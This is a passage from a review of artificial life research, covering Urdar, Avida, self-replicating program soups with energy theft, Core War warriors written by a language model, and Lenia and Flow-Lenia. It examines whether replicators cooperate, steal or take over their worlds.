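Gerlee and Lundh (2010), in *Productivity and Diversity in a Cross-Feeding Population of Artificial Organisms*, built a system called Urdar that, unlike Avida, has no list of rewarded functions. Its organisms feed on strings of 100 binary digits. Each organism applies one of 256 rules to a string and gains energy if the result is more disordered than the original. It then returns the altered string to a common pool, where another organism may extract more energy from it. Biologists call this cross-feeding, and some bacteria feed on the waste of others in this way.

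Urdar's 1,024 organisms have no code for copying themselves. The simulation copies those that extract energy and is more likely to copy those that extract more. Each offspring replaces a random individual. Fresh, orderly strings replace old ones at a rate that Gerlee and Lundh varied a hundredfold.

As the flow increased, the population's energy uptake rose from about 5 to 35 bits per update. Its diversity fell from the equivalent of about five equally common species at the slowest flow to about 1.3 at the fastest, where one species dominated. Reproduction rose only fourfold over the same range, so the diverse populations used their supply about 25 times as efficiently.

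The difference came from how long strings stayed in the pool. At the slowest flow, organisms fed on a string about six times before it left, compared with about once at the fastest. Partly used strings served as new kinds of food. Gerlee and Lundh tested every pair of species and found that many pairs could coexist, because each species extracted energy better from the other's leftovers than from its own. One species that began at 90% of the population soon fell close to extinction, then recovered and settled at about a fifth.

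Some species also formed rock-paper-scissors cycles. Rule 141 did better than rule 126, which did better than rule 134, which did better than rule 141. At low flow, species continually replaced one another.

### Lasting diversity, changing species

Avida's communities also keep changing, even when the number of species stays about the same. Olson and colleagues repeated Chow and colleagues' set-up at 10 units per update, with 100 runs per treatment, each lasting a million updates. Undisturbed populations ended with an average of 3.55 species. In other treatments, they killed random organisms halfway through, leaving between one and 500 alive. The final number of species did not differ significantly from that in undisturbed runs, even when only one organism had survived.

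The case with one survivor is a strong test of whether a takeover lasts, because that organism began with no competitors and was the ancestor of everything that followed. Its descendants refilled the world and split into several species again, so the lineage's success did not let one type keep all the resources.

Olson and colleagues tested whether the same species persisted by comparing how the species in each community divided the resources. Over the second half of an undisturbed run, about 25,000 generations, this division changed about four-fifths as much as it differed between unrelated communities. Total use of each resource was nearly the same across treatments. The community as a whole kept using all the resources, even as its species changed which ones they specialised in.

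The researchers note that all nine resources were worth the same, which may make it unusually easy for a species to switch between them. New species sometimes displaced old ones. Chow and colleagues occasionally saw a new species drive out two others at once, although diversity often recovered. Chow later ran 350 trials, with mutation off, that introduced species from one evolved community into another, and never saw more than one species die out in any one trial. When a resident disappeared, it tended to be the one whose use of resources was most like the invader's. An invader could therefore replace another species without taking over the whole community.

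### Expansion that the design rules out

Avida's design made some kinds of expansion impossible in these experiments. The population stayed at 3,000 organisms, so no lineage could spread into empty space, and a community could not grow larger by gathering more energy. Every organism occupied one cell and had 100 instructions, so none could take up more memory or copy itself faster by shrinking its genome, as Tierra's programs did. There were no parasites or predators. The experimenters also chose the nine rewarded functions and set their value, so no lineage could discover another source of energy.

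Organisms could still evolve to copy themselves more efficiently or to use different resources. The experiments are good evidence that selection on these traits can produce stable coexistence, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if organisms could enlarge their territory or seize what others had gathered. The coexistence also depended on the experimenters' rule that rewards fall with use, whereas Tierra's hosts and parasites limited one another without such a rule.

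Avida's fixed population size also matters when resources are abundant. Extra food can give each organism more, but it cannot increase the number of organisms. If the population could grow, it might use up the surplus until resources were scarce again and rare types regained their advantage. Østman and colleagues let population size vary in their model and found about as much specialisation as in fixed populations of the same size. But at high resource inflow, the population grew too large for them to simulate, so it remains unknown whether abundance would still lead to a takeover in a population free to grow.

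### Helping relatives, and the organisms that cheat

Other Avida experiments let organisms give energy to their neighbours. *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) used a grid of 3,600 cells, where offspring landed near a parent. Each donation took 5 units of energy from the giver and gave the recipient 50. The first organisms donated nothing, but mutation could add instructions for donating to a parent, an offspring or a random neighbour.

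Across 50 runs, organisms evolved to donate to relatives, each making nearly the maximum of 100 donations. Donating leaves the donor worse off but helps copies of the gene for donating spread. Kin selection theory predicts this behavior when the recipient's gain, multiplied by its relatedness to the donor, exceeds the donor's loss. Here relatedness has to exceed 5/50, or 0.1, and parent and offspring have a relatedness of about 0.5.

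Indiscriminate giving did not evolve. When the researchers removed the option of donating to relatives, organisms donated to random neighbours less often than they executed an instruction that did nothing. This is surprising at first because neighbours on such a grid are often related. One possible reason is that helped relatives may only crowd out one another, which is how Rankin and colleagues explain why local restraint can fail.

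Altruism spread more readily when organisms targeted their help more accurately at other altruists. Donating to genetically similar neighbours displaced donating to parents and offspring. The researchers then added an instruction that made organisms donate only to others that used it, which should have been more accurate still. It failed at first because an organism that had donated once qualified for as much help as one that had donated a hundred times. It succeeded when organisms had to make 100 donations to qualify for help, or when each level of giving had its own recognisable marker.

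*Suicidal selection* (Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria, 2019) tested a more extreme sacrifice. The researchers gave organisms access to an instruction that had a 5% chance of killing the organism that executed it. When an organism died this way, relatives within two cells received a fivefold increase in processor speed, which benefited their offspring. The researchers turned off the rewards for logic functions, so organisms could not speed up their processors in any other way. After about 2,000 generations, 12.5% of organisms executed the instruction, compared with 0.09% in control runs in which the deaths helped no other organisms.

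In another version, an organism could execute an instruction that killed it and cut the processor speed of unrelated neighbours to a fifth, leaving relatives unaffected. About 7% of organisms did so. An organism that dies this way can no longer reproduce, but its lineage gains a larger share of the grid. Self-sacrifice can therefore be an expansionist strategy for a lineage.

Cheaters could undo the evolution of suicide that helped relatives. These organisms counted as relatives and received the benefit but lacked the suicide instruction. Vostinar and colleagues varied how many of the 100 instructions could differ between organisms that counted as relatives. With a limit of three, about 10% of organisms executed the suicide instruction. With a limit of 100, every neighbour counted as a relative, and the figure fell to 0.05%, no higher than in the controls. By update 2,000, each death in those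 populations helped an average of 18 neighbours that would never do the same, compared with about five with a limit of three.

The strictest definition, which counted only identical organisms as relatives, was not the best either, with 7.6% executing the suicide instruction. Few neighbours qualified for help when the trait first appeared, and even carriers of the instruction lost the benefit if they had a mutation elsewhere in their genome. Avida measured these genetic differences perfectly and without burdening the organisms, which made cheaters easier to exclude than they would be if organisms had to evolve their own way to recognise relatives.

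## Replicators that arise from random code, and whether they steal energy

Tierra and Avida each begin with a hand-written program that copies itself. Some newer systems begin with random bytes, so copying has to arise before selection can favour one copier over another. In these systems, a program can reproduce only by overwriting a neighbour or partner, so reproduction always takes memory from another program. The remaining question is whether programs also evolve to take more than copying requires, such as a partner's energy.

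### A soup without an ancestor

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as one program. It then cuts the joined string in half and returns both halves to the soup. The main experiments use a simple language called BFF, in which ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the rest are data. Some instructions copy a byte from one place in the joined string to another, so a program can rewrite itself or its partner.

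The number of programs never changes. A program S that copies itself does so by overwriting the 64 bytes of any other program F, so reproduction has the form S + F → 2S. Tierra's write protection would have prevented this overwriting.

A replicator in this soup can spread fast. Suppose every program has one encounter per epoch, and a replicator copies itself whenever its code comes first in the joined string and survives whenever it comes second. While it is rare, its numbers grow by half each epoch, so one copy needs about 27 epochs to fill half the soup. In practice, when a replicator comes second, its partner's code runs first and may destroy it. When the researchers added one hand-written replicator to a random soup, replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Most replicators probably disappear early by chance, as most beneficial mutants do.

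Without that help, replicators arose and took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. They took over within 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so few of the successful replicators can have been in the soup from the start. The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since many copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. The 40% therefore leaves out any replicators that arose but died out before taking over.

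Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same group, separated the two events in *BFF* by testing each program directly for the ability to copy itself. In ordinary runs, the first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million encounters, which meant testing 5 million programs. Generating programs at random, with no encounters, took an average of 29 million programs when every byte value was equally likely, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions. The 2024 paper had concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other, but random generation with the instruction-rich mix needed less than a tenth as many programs as the ordinary runs.

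A takeover still requires encounters, since a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled encounters in which copying would have combined too many previously copied fragments. Replicators still appeared under this restriction but did not take over the soup.

How often replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they never arose. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant with a 25-byte replicator, but none arose in it either, even after billions of executions. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, although many different sequences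 might be able to replicate.

When the researchers put a hand-written replicator into either SUBLEQ soup, it often took over quickly. These languages made it hard for replicators to arise, but once one existed, it expanded much as replicators did elsewhere.

### Better copiers replace earlier ones

After a takeover, a replicator's partners are mostly other replicators, so a new variant can spread only by replacing them. Replicators spread more slowly on a grid where programs meet only nearby programs than in a well-mixed soup, because the time they need grows with the length of the grid's sides rather than with the logarithm of the population. Several variants can therefore persist while they compete. In one Forth run, a single replicator covered the grid and its descendants later diversified. Variants that persist together may be coexisting stably, or one may be slowly replacing the others.

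Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor. At first, several variants that copied themselves by pushing values onto the stack, an area of temporary memory, formed a mixed community. Replicators that used a block-copy instruction then spread across the grid and replaced them. The researchers often saw several such takeovers in a row in one run.

Cicala and colleagues studied this replacement in more detail. The early copiers needed a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes of the program. The later ones needed only a few bytes because they used LDIR, a block-copy instruction that repeats automatically. They were also more likely to keep working after random changes to their code. In some runs, programs that solved a mathematical task were more likely to get an encounter and thus a chance to reproduce. This sped up the change, because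 compact copiers had room for code that solves tasks. Compact copiers also took over without tasks, though. When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions, a more complicated copying loop took over instead, but it did so consistently only when there were tasks to solve.

Every program still had 32 bytes, so the compact copiers spread without any individual program gaining a larger share of memory. They were more successful because their copying code broke less often and, where there were tasks, left room for other code.

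Selection can also favour longer programs when they copy more reliably. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran Forth on one long tape of 65,536 bytes, with no boundaries between programs and execution starting at random positions. Starting in the middle of a replicator usually caused an error. The evolved replicators tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of a short copying loop, which made such errors less likely. The extra code reduced the number of copies each run could make, so selection did not favour speed alone.

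### Core War: programs rewarded for destroying rivals

Unlike these soups, Core War, a programming game from 1984, rewards programs for harming each other. People write programs called warriors, which share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. Each warrior starts with one process, or point of execution, and can create more. The warriors take turns executing instructions, and any warrior can read or overwrite any cell. A warrior can kill a rival's process by placing a DAT instruction where that process is about to run. The last warrior with a running process wins. Common strategies are scattering DAT instructions through memory, searching for the enemy before attacking, and making many copies of the warrior.

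In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write warriors and propose changes to them. Fitness was imposed, because in each round the software searched for a warrior that did well against all the previous rounds' winners. At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors share a fixed reward. If two warriors both survive to the end, each scores 1. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer scores 1.5 and its victim 0.5.

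Over many rounds, the warriors became better at beating or tying human-written opponents that they had not met during the search. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave somewhat more alike, though their code remained just as varied. The most successful warriors created many processes but touched relatively little memory. A rival has to stop every process to win, so extra processes make a warrior hard to kill. Touching more memory helped mainly warriors with few processes. So even with a direct reward for eliminating rivals, the best strategy was usually to multiply processes. Kumar and colleagues describe the averages behind this comparison as a rough guide, because each warrior's score depends on its opponents.

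Programs can behave quite differently without such a reward. In Coreworld, an older system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, programs shared memory and drew on local energy supplies, but no one scored them. Copiers only two instructions long often took over. When Coreworld's designers added a more complex replicator, it failed to take over, and its own copying errors eventually drove it extinct.

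### A soup with energy to steal

Coreworld's programs used energy to run each instruction, but the system had no special instruction for stealing it. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added such an instruction to a Z80 soup. The soup contains 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. The population is either well-mixed or local, with the programs on a grid where each meets only its four immediate neighbours.

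Every program receives 24 units of energy per epoch and can store up to 255. Each instruction uses one unit, so a program that neither steals nor loses energy can average at most about 24 instructions per epoch. The simulation joins two programs into a ring of 64 bytes, gives each its own processor, and lets both run. The chance that a program executes the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy. If one program has 60 units and the other has 20, the first has a 75% chance of executing the next instruction. The simulation recalculates these chances after every instruction and, when the run ends, splits the ring into two programs.

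The new instruction, STEAL, takes energy from the partner but gives only part of it to the program that executes it. In the main experiments, that program receives 80% and the rest disappears. Jha and colleagues call a program a defector if it executes STEAL while replicating, and a cooperator if it does not.

The researchers estimated the cost of copying from the shortest copier that they could write by hand, which was 11 bytes long. Suppose that both programs pay 11 units to copy themselves and that a thief takes 10 units, of which it keeps 8. The change in a program's energy over one encounter is then:

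| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 10 = 3 |
| **Program steals** | 24 − 11 + 8 = 21 | 24 − 11 + 8 − 10 = 11 |

A program ends up with 8 more units of energy if it steals, whatever its partner does. But two thieves end up with 11 units each, while two programs that don't steal end up with 13 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. If energy translated directly into offspring in a well-mixed population, thieves would take over, because they would average 8 units more than the others however common they became. In a population with equal numbers of each type, for example, thieves would average 16 units and the others 8.

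### How much stealing evolved

Replicators arose in these soups, but the amount of stealing settled at a low level. Jha and colleagues ran the main experiments for 6 million epochs, using several fixed sizes of theft and a version that let programs set the size themselves. The result held in every case, even in well-mixed populations where programs could not recognise or remember one another.

One recorded encounter shows how a program that does not steal can win. That program began with 200 units of energy, and the thief had 157. The thief's first STEAL took 16 units from the other program and left the thief with 11 more, after rounding and the energy the instruction used. The other program then overwrote that STEAL instruction. A second theft put the thief ahead, 179 units to 165. But the thief's code was a loop, and when it returned to the overwritten spot, the new bytes sent its processor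 to an instruction that halted it. The other program, though it had less energy, then began copying itself over the thief.

The researchers turned mutation off to check whether it was breaking the STEAL instruction faster than selection could spread it. They put working replicators into 1% of a random soup and the STEAL instruction into another 1%. Defectors remained below 20% of the population in both the well-mixed and the local versions, so mutation alone cannot explain the low level of stealing. Because both types began among random programs, the experiment shows which type spreads better among random programs. It is weaker evidence about whether a few defectors could invade an established population of non-defectors.

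In another experiment, the researchers shortened STEAL from two bytes to one, which made it easier to evolve and harder for mutation to break. They tested six sizes of theft at four levels of efficiency, with ten runs of each combination. Defectors were a minority on average, but they were not rare under some settings. Their average share was 11.1% for thefts of 4 units, 16.8% for 8, 31.3% for 16, 7.5% for 24, 22.6% for 32 and 30.0% for 64.

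The efficiency of theft made little difference to the share of defectors, which averaged 21.0% of the population when thieves kept a quarter of what they took and 20.4% when they kept 95%. This suggests that thieves were not held back mainly by the energy that theft destroys, which fell from 7.5 units to 0.5 for every 10 taken. The amount a thief gained per theft had a slight effect, with a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between runs.

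These figures are hard to reconcile with part of the explanation that Jha and colleagues offer. They argue that theft drains the energy that a pair needs in order to run, so that thieves copy slowly or starve before they finish, while other programs build up reserves that make them faster in later encounters. Their mathematical model gives a condition for starvation. A defector that steals with each write will exhaust the pair's energy before finishing its copy if

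2 × income < copying cost × (1 + (1 − efficiency) × theft).

If income is 24, copying uses 11 units and efficiency is 0.8, the inequality becomes 48 < 11 × (1 + 0.2 × theft). Thefts larger than about 16.8 units should therefore fail. The theft of 10 units in the payoff example is too small to cause starvation, even if the thief repeats it with each of its 11 writes.

The condition also assumes that every theft takes the full amount. Eleven thefts of 17 units would remove 187 units, but a partner with no reserves has only its income of 24. Energy cannot fall below zero, so the thief could take at most 24 units, of which about 5 would disappear. It would still have enough energy to finish copying. Large thefts also did not consistently fail in the experiments. In the runs without mutation, there was less stealing with thefts of 32 units than with thefts of 16, as the argument predicts. But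 with the one-byte instruction, thefts of 64 units produced almost the largest share of defectors.

In one variant, stealing spread through a large part of the population when the richer program in each pair always ran first. When the simulation chose the order at random, stealing remained rare or brought no gain in average energy. For this variant, the researchers added an instruction for giving energy away, stopped a program's income whenever it had more than 128 units, let programs meet only their neighbours, and fixed each theft at 16 units.

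The result reversed again when the researchers changed which program supplied the energy for each instruction. In the variant where stealing spread, the energy came from the program whose processor executed the instruction. When it came instead from the program whose memory the processor was using, giving energy away became the dominant behaviour. Whether programs evolved to take energy or give it therefore depended on rules for deducting energy that seem to have little to do with stealing.

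### Why the order of events matters

Mutation and wasted energy may not fully explain why theft stays limited. Another possible reason is that programs can evolve the timing of their copying as well as whether they steal. Jha and colleagues examined this with a much simpler model. Each of 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects, and the simulation pairs them at random. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each. A defector paired with a cooperator gains 3.5 units, and the cooperator loses 2. Two defectors lose 0.5 each.

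One agent in each pair then replaces the other's strategy with its own. Its chance of doing so equals its share of the pair's energy. The researchers varied only the order of events:

- **Interact, compare energy, copy.** If a cooperator and a defector both start with 10 units, they have 8 and 13.5 after interacting. The defector therefore has a 63% chance of replacing the cooperator. Defection took over, even though a population of defectors loses energy.
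- **Compare energy, interact, copy.** With 10 units each, both now have an even chance of winning, because the comparison happens before the defector gains anything. Cooperation took over.
- **Compare energy, copy, interact.** By the time the agents interact, both have the same strategy. Pairs of cooperators gain energy and pairs of defectors lose it. Cooperation took over again.

The second result is less obvious than the third, because the defector still takes energy from the cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator gives defection no advantage over cooperation, however, because the winner's strategy ends up in both positions. Its lineage inherits both the 3.5 units gained and the 2 units lost, whichever strategy wins. The difference between the strategies comes from the other pairs, where two cooperators gain 4 units between them and two defectors lose 1.

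Timing also decides the outcome in an earlier example from evolutionary game theory. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) describes populations whose members interact with a fixed set of neighbours. Under weak selection, this structure does not help cooperators if a parent reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. If an individual dies first and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, cooperators can thrive if the benefit they give, divided by the payoff they give up, exceeds the number of neighbours.

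Jha and colleagues next let the order of events evolve. Each agent inherited a strategy and one of the three orders, and the agent that won an initial comparison of energy set the order for the pair. Half the population began as defectors. Cooperation took over when pairs of defectors lost energy or broke even. Cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population when two defectors gained 1 unit each, though a pair of cooperators gained more than that.

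In the simplified model, timing can reverse the outcome without any change in the payoffs. It is less clear that timing explains the results in the Z80 soup. There, energy affects which program runs next after every instruction, so a program can benefit from stealing immediately, much as it does in the order that favours defectors. A program can limit this advantage by overwriting its partner early, as happened in the recorded encounter, but one encounter does not show how common that was. The variant in which stealing spread is also hard to explain by timing, because energy before the encounter decided which program ran first, and this favours cooperation in the simplified model. The cut-off in income may have mattered more, since stealing was one of the few ways to rise above 128 units.

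### Unequal incomes and shared tasks

In the main experiments, every program received the same income. Jha and colleagues also ran experiments in which income depended on a program's location. In these, well-mixed populations ended up with little energy and simple replicators, while populations in which programs interacted with their neighbours kept much more energy and evolved more complex programs. In the local populations, efficient replicators first arose in high-income areas and later spread into poorer ones. This expansion into unoccupied territory depended on replicators becoming efficient enough to survive there.

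The researchers attribute the failure of the well-mixed populations to unpredictable energy income. A program could not adapt to a rich or poor area because its copies might land anywhere. The collapse was therefore a loss of energy and complexity, not a takeover by programs that steal. When energy incomes were equal, stealing stayed low in both kinds of population, and local encounters mainly made the replicators more complex and more alike.

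In a further experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. Free energy was available only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a threshold, such as 25% of capacity. A program could add a constant to its own input (the solo task) or add its partner's input to its own (the joint task). The payoffs formed another prisoner's dilemma. If both programs solved the joint task, each received 144 units, six times the usual income. If both solved solo tasks, each received 120. If they solved different tasks, the solo solver received 168 and the joint solver 48.

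Programs evolved to favour the joint task, and stealing rose temporarily during this shift before falling again. Programs produced more joint solutions when encounters were local than when they were random. They solved fewer tasks of either kind when free energy was more plentiful. When they could no longer read their partner's input directly and had to evolve a way to communicate it, joint solutions fell sharply and solo solutions became more common.

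These tasks test whether programs avoid a selfish strategy other than theft, but the researchers chose the rewards. When the first program solves the joint task, the simulation immediately gives energy to both that program and its partner, so programs did not have to develop a way to share energy.

### What "cooperation" means here

Programs that do not steal energy still reproduce by overwriting their partners, so calling them cooperative can be misleading. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that "cooperation does not mean harmlessness in general". They use the word because energy left with the partner remains available for future computation. But if a non-stealing program overwrites its partner completely, the partner's code does not survive to use that energy, which goes to the new copy in that half of the ring.

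Leaving energy alone can therefore benefit the copier's own lineage, even without concern for the partner or restraint in copying. This differs from the restraint that some simulated predators evolve when they would otherwise exhaust the food around them and their offspring. Energy theft was limited in the experiments, but replicators still reproduced by overwriting others, which is another way of taking from them.

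Jha and colleagues also excluded theft without loss because it would shift evolution towards pure competition. If a thief kept all 10 units that it took, the four payoffs would be 23, 13, 13 and 3. Two thieves would then do as well as two programs that did not steal, so there would be no dilemma. Defectors were no more common at 95% efficiency than at 25%, which gives some reason to think that lossless theft would not suddenly take over, but no run tested 100%.

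The researchers also chose how scarce to make energy, after trying incomes between 12 and 64 units in preliminary runs. Programs with too little energy starved before they could copy themselves, while those with too much got everything they needed from the environment and their social behaviour mattered less. They chose 24 units because it lay between these extremes, so the main results come from a fairly narrow range of conditions.

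Programs could also run down the population's energy without stealing. When Jha and colleagues disabled STEAL, populations that replicated more often ended up with less energy. This resembles the component tragedy of tall forest trees.

Disabling STEAL did not stop programs from exploiting their partners either. In some of these runs, the simulation deducted energy for each instruction from the program whose memory the processor was using. Programs evolved to move their processors into the partner's half of the ring and copy from there, which used the partner's energy instead of their own. The researchers describe this strategy as both mutualistic and exploitative, and it persisted almost exclusively among neighbours.

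## Lenia and Flow-Lenia: patterns that compete for matter

Tierra, Avida and the random soups contain programs, each with a definite place in memory. Lenia instead has "creatures", which are patches of activity that hold together as they drift across a grid. In the basic form of its successor, Flow-Lenia, the rules allow a creature to grow only by converting matter that belonged to another creature.

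### One rule for the whole grid

Lenia is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly update their values according to the values around them. The best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, has only live and dead cells. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, allowed any value from 0 to 1 and a much wider neighbourhood. At each step, the simulation takes a weighted average of the values around a cell, with the heaviest weights on one or more rings. A growth function, G, turns this average into a number between −1 and 1, and the cell's value changes by a small fraction, dt, of that number:

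new value = old value + dt × G(average), cut off at 0 and 1.

G is positive only when the average is close to a preferred level, μ. A second parameter, σ, sets how close it has to be:

G(u) = 2 exp(−(u − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1.

For *Orbium*, a disc-shaped creature that glides across the grid, μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.016. G is zero where the neighbourhood average differs from μ by σ√(2 ln 2), or about 0.019. A cell therefore gains value when that average is between about 0.131 and 0.169, and loses value when it is lower or higher.

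Because the window is so narrow, small changes to the parameters often make a creature vanish or spread uncontrollably across the grid. Chan catalogued more than 400 species, many of them found by adjusting parameters by hand and keeping patterns that survived, looked new or were pleasing to watch. Much as in the horse breeding described earlier, a person did much of the selecting, so the catalogue shows what Lenia's rule permits and what a person liked, but not what would win a competition.

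The 2018 system had no known self-replicating creatures. Chan (2020), in *Lenia and Expanded Universe*, found some after adding more weighting patterns, called kernels, and more layers of cells, called channels. Their offspring eventually fill all the available space unless creatures vanish almost as fast as they multiply. *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) describes a simpler rule that also produces units that move and copy themselves.

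Patterns that fill the grid expand into empty space, but this is not an evolved strategy. Every cell in a Lenia world follows the same rule, so no creature can pass on a changed version of it, and creatures that need different rules can never meet. Some of Chan's later rules support several forms of creature, which usually produce offspring of the same form and occasionally switch from one form to another, but the rule fixes which forms are possible. Cells can also gain value without others losing it, so growth in one place need not cause shrinkage elsewhere. Chan's search software discards patterns that fill the grid, so their frequency in the catalogue is weak evidence of how often they arise.

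### Matter that has to come from somewhere

*Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2022) treats a cell's value as an amount of matter. The growth function now measures how attractive each location is, rather than creating or destroying matter, and matter flows towards more attractive places. A second force pushes matter out of crowded cells. In the usual settings, this force has a quarter of the total weight when a cell holds half of a critical amount of matter, and all of the weight at the critical amount. All the matter that leaves a cell spreads over a small square around its destination, so the total never changes.

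Conserving matter makes compact creatures much easier to find. When the researchers ran the same 105 random settings in both systems, most of the Lenia patterns vanished or exploded, while most of the Flow-Lenia patterns stayed compact. They also used an evolutionary algorithm to search for fast-moving creatures, scoring each pattern by how far its centre of mass travelled. In Lenia, every pattern the algorithm produced exploded. Unlimited growth was thus a by-product of scoring for movement, and it was possible only because Lenia does not conserve matter.

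Flow-Lenia also adds heredity. As matter moves, it carries its own set of weights, which determine how strongly it responds to each kernel. If a creature divides, both halves have the same weights. Random changes to the weights in a small patch act as mutations. Creatures with different weights can live in the same world, although the shapes of the kernels and the growth functions stay fixed for the whole run.

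### Whose weights survive

When matter with different weights arrives in the same cell, only one set of weights survives. All the matter stays and takes on those weights, so one creature converts part of another into itself. Plantec and colleagues also considered averaging the weights, but then every meeting would produce a new blend and no creature could convert another.

They chose a lottery. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the amounts of matter arriving from different cells, the chance that the weights from cell i survive is

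exp(mᵢ) / (exp(m₁) + exp(m₂) + …).

This rule favours larger amounts, but not in proportion to their size. Suppose matter arrives from two cells that belong to different creatures, and the first sends twice as much as the second:

| Amounts arriving | Chance that the larger amount wins | Average change in the larger sender's matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 52% | −0.04 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 62% | −0.07 |
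| 4 and 2 | 88% | +1.28 |

If the lottery were proportional to matter, the larger sender would win 67% of the time and neither side would gain on average. Under the actual rule, the smaller sender gains on average when little matter is arriving, because it has an almost even chance of winning and less matter to lose. The larger sender gains when a lot of matter is arriving. Each sending cell also enters the lottery separately. By this arithmetic, a creature does better by spreading its matter thinly over many cells where matter is sparse, and by concentrating it where matter is dense. The kind of expansion that selection favours could therefore depend on a formula the designers chose to make creatures compete.

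The researchers also used a version without chance, in which the creature that sends the most matter to a contested cell converts all of its rivals' matter there, even if it sends only slightly more.

### Takeovers and survivors

In one early run, Plantec and colleagues placed 144 creatures with different weights on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid and simulated 200,000 steps. Some types took over large parts of the world by converting others, and the world then settled into a more stable state in which more than one type survived. A few of the surviving creatures consisted of two types, one forming a kind of membrane around a nucleus made of the other.

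A longer paper with the same short title, *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025), studied evolution more systematically. The researchers ran each simulation for 500,000 steps and repeated it with five sets of random numbers. Each world began with 64 creatures, and matter carried 45 weights. Mutations hit blocks of 10 by 10 cells, since neighbours would quickly have overrun a mutant that occupied a single cell. The mutations were large because the researchers drew the random changes from the same distribution as the original weights. A single mutation changed a creature's weights by about 70% of the typical distance between two unrelated founders.

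The researchers compared three versions of the world:

- In the basic version, the total amount of matter stayed constant, so creatures could grow only at one another's expense.
- In the dissipative version, the simulation regularly removed matter from random patches and added new creatures with random weights in one corner.
- In the food version, all creatures steadily lost matter and could replace it by eating food or by converting other creatures.

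In all three, the researchers saw some types take over others and drive them extinct, while mutation produced new types that survived. Other types formed stable structures together without displacing one another. In one run of the food version, a chart of the weights over time shows three main branches, one of which died out while two survived. Taking from others can spread in Flow-Lenia, but these runs do not show that it reliably leads to one type taking over the world.

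The number of types rose quickly and then stayed roughly constant, whatever the mutation rate. Higher mutation rates produced more types, but less than proportionally. Plantec and colleagues take this as a sign of competition, because without competition the number of types should grow in proportion to the mutation rate. But limited matter would have the same effect even if no type were better than any other, because types would disappear by chance about as fast as mutations added them. A steady number of types is also weak evidence of stable coexistence, because even a tiny difference in weights counts as a new type, and the measurements do not show whether a type recovers when it becomes rare.

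Random mutations may also have made spreading useful. Plantec and colleagues point out that a type that only defends itself risks disappearing, since a single mutation can rewrite all its matter. A type spread over a larger area is safer. Ray's apocalypse in network Tierra similarly made it fatal for a lineage to stay in one place. The pressure in Flow-Lenia is milder, but in both systems the designers added the hazard that creates it.

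### What evolutionary activity measures

The researchers compared the three versions using evolutionary activity, a family of measures meant to detect evolution without defining fitness. The simpler of the two measures they used adds up the matter a type has held over time. A type that holds 10 units at each of 1,000 measurements scores 10,000. The score drops to zero if the type goes extinct, and the world's activity is the sum of all the scores.

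This sum cannot be used to tell a takeover from coexistence. When total matter is constant, the sum rises as fast with one type holding all the matter as with ten types sharing it indefinitely. Only extinctions lower it, which probably explains why activity was lower at high mutation rates, where types replace one another more quickly.

The second version counts only increases in a type's share of the matter, squares them and multiplies by the total amount of matter. If a type's share jumps from 10% to 30% between two measurements, its score rises by 0.2² = 0.04 times the total. If the share rises by the same amount in four equal steps, the score rises by only 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 times the total. Sudden expansion therefore raises the score more than gradual expansion, and neither a stable community nor a completed takeover adds to it.

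By both measures, activity was higher in the dissipative and food versions than in the basic one. However, both measures depend on how much matter the world contains, which was constant only in the basic version. When the researchers divided by total matter, the basic version had the highest average activity and the dissipative version by far the lowest, while the food version caught up with the basic one by the end. Plantec and colleagues had expected the need to find food and a steady supply of new types to make evolution more active, but there is no sign that either did after the correction.

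Diversity, meaning how far apart the surviving types were, kept rising in the basic version, levelled off sooner in the food version and stayed much lower in the dissipative one. Continued divergence makes it unlikely that one type was steadily absorbing the rest, but it does not prove that selection favoured variety. The weights can grow without limit, so repeated mutation can make lineages diverge by chance.

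Hamon, Oudeyer and Moulin-Frier (2025), all co-authors of Plantec, have also automated the search for Flow-Lenia worlds with interesting behaviour, using evolutionary activity as one of the measures that guide it. The worlds found this way can show what is possible in Flow-Lenia, but they are poor evidence of what usually happens because the search favours unusual behaviour.

### Networks trained to take territory

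In Flow-Lenia, creatures change only through mutation and conversion. *Petri Dish NCA*, by Zhang, Risi and Darlow, describes a system built by the company Sakana AI in 2025 in which the competitors learn during the run. The system puts up to 15 small neural networks on one grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each network is a neural cellular automaton, which takes a small region around a cell as input and outputs a proposed change to that cell's state.

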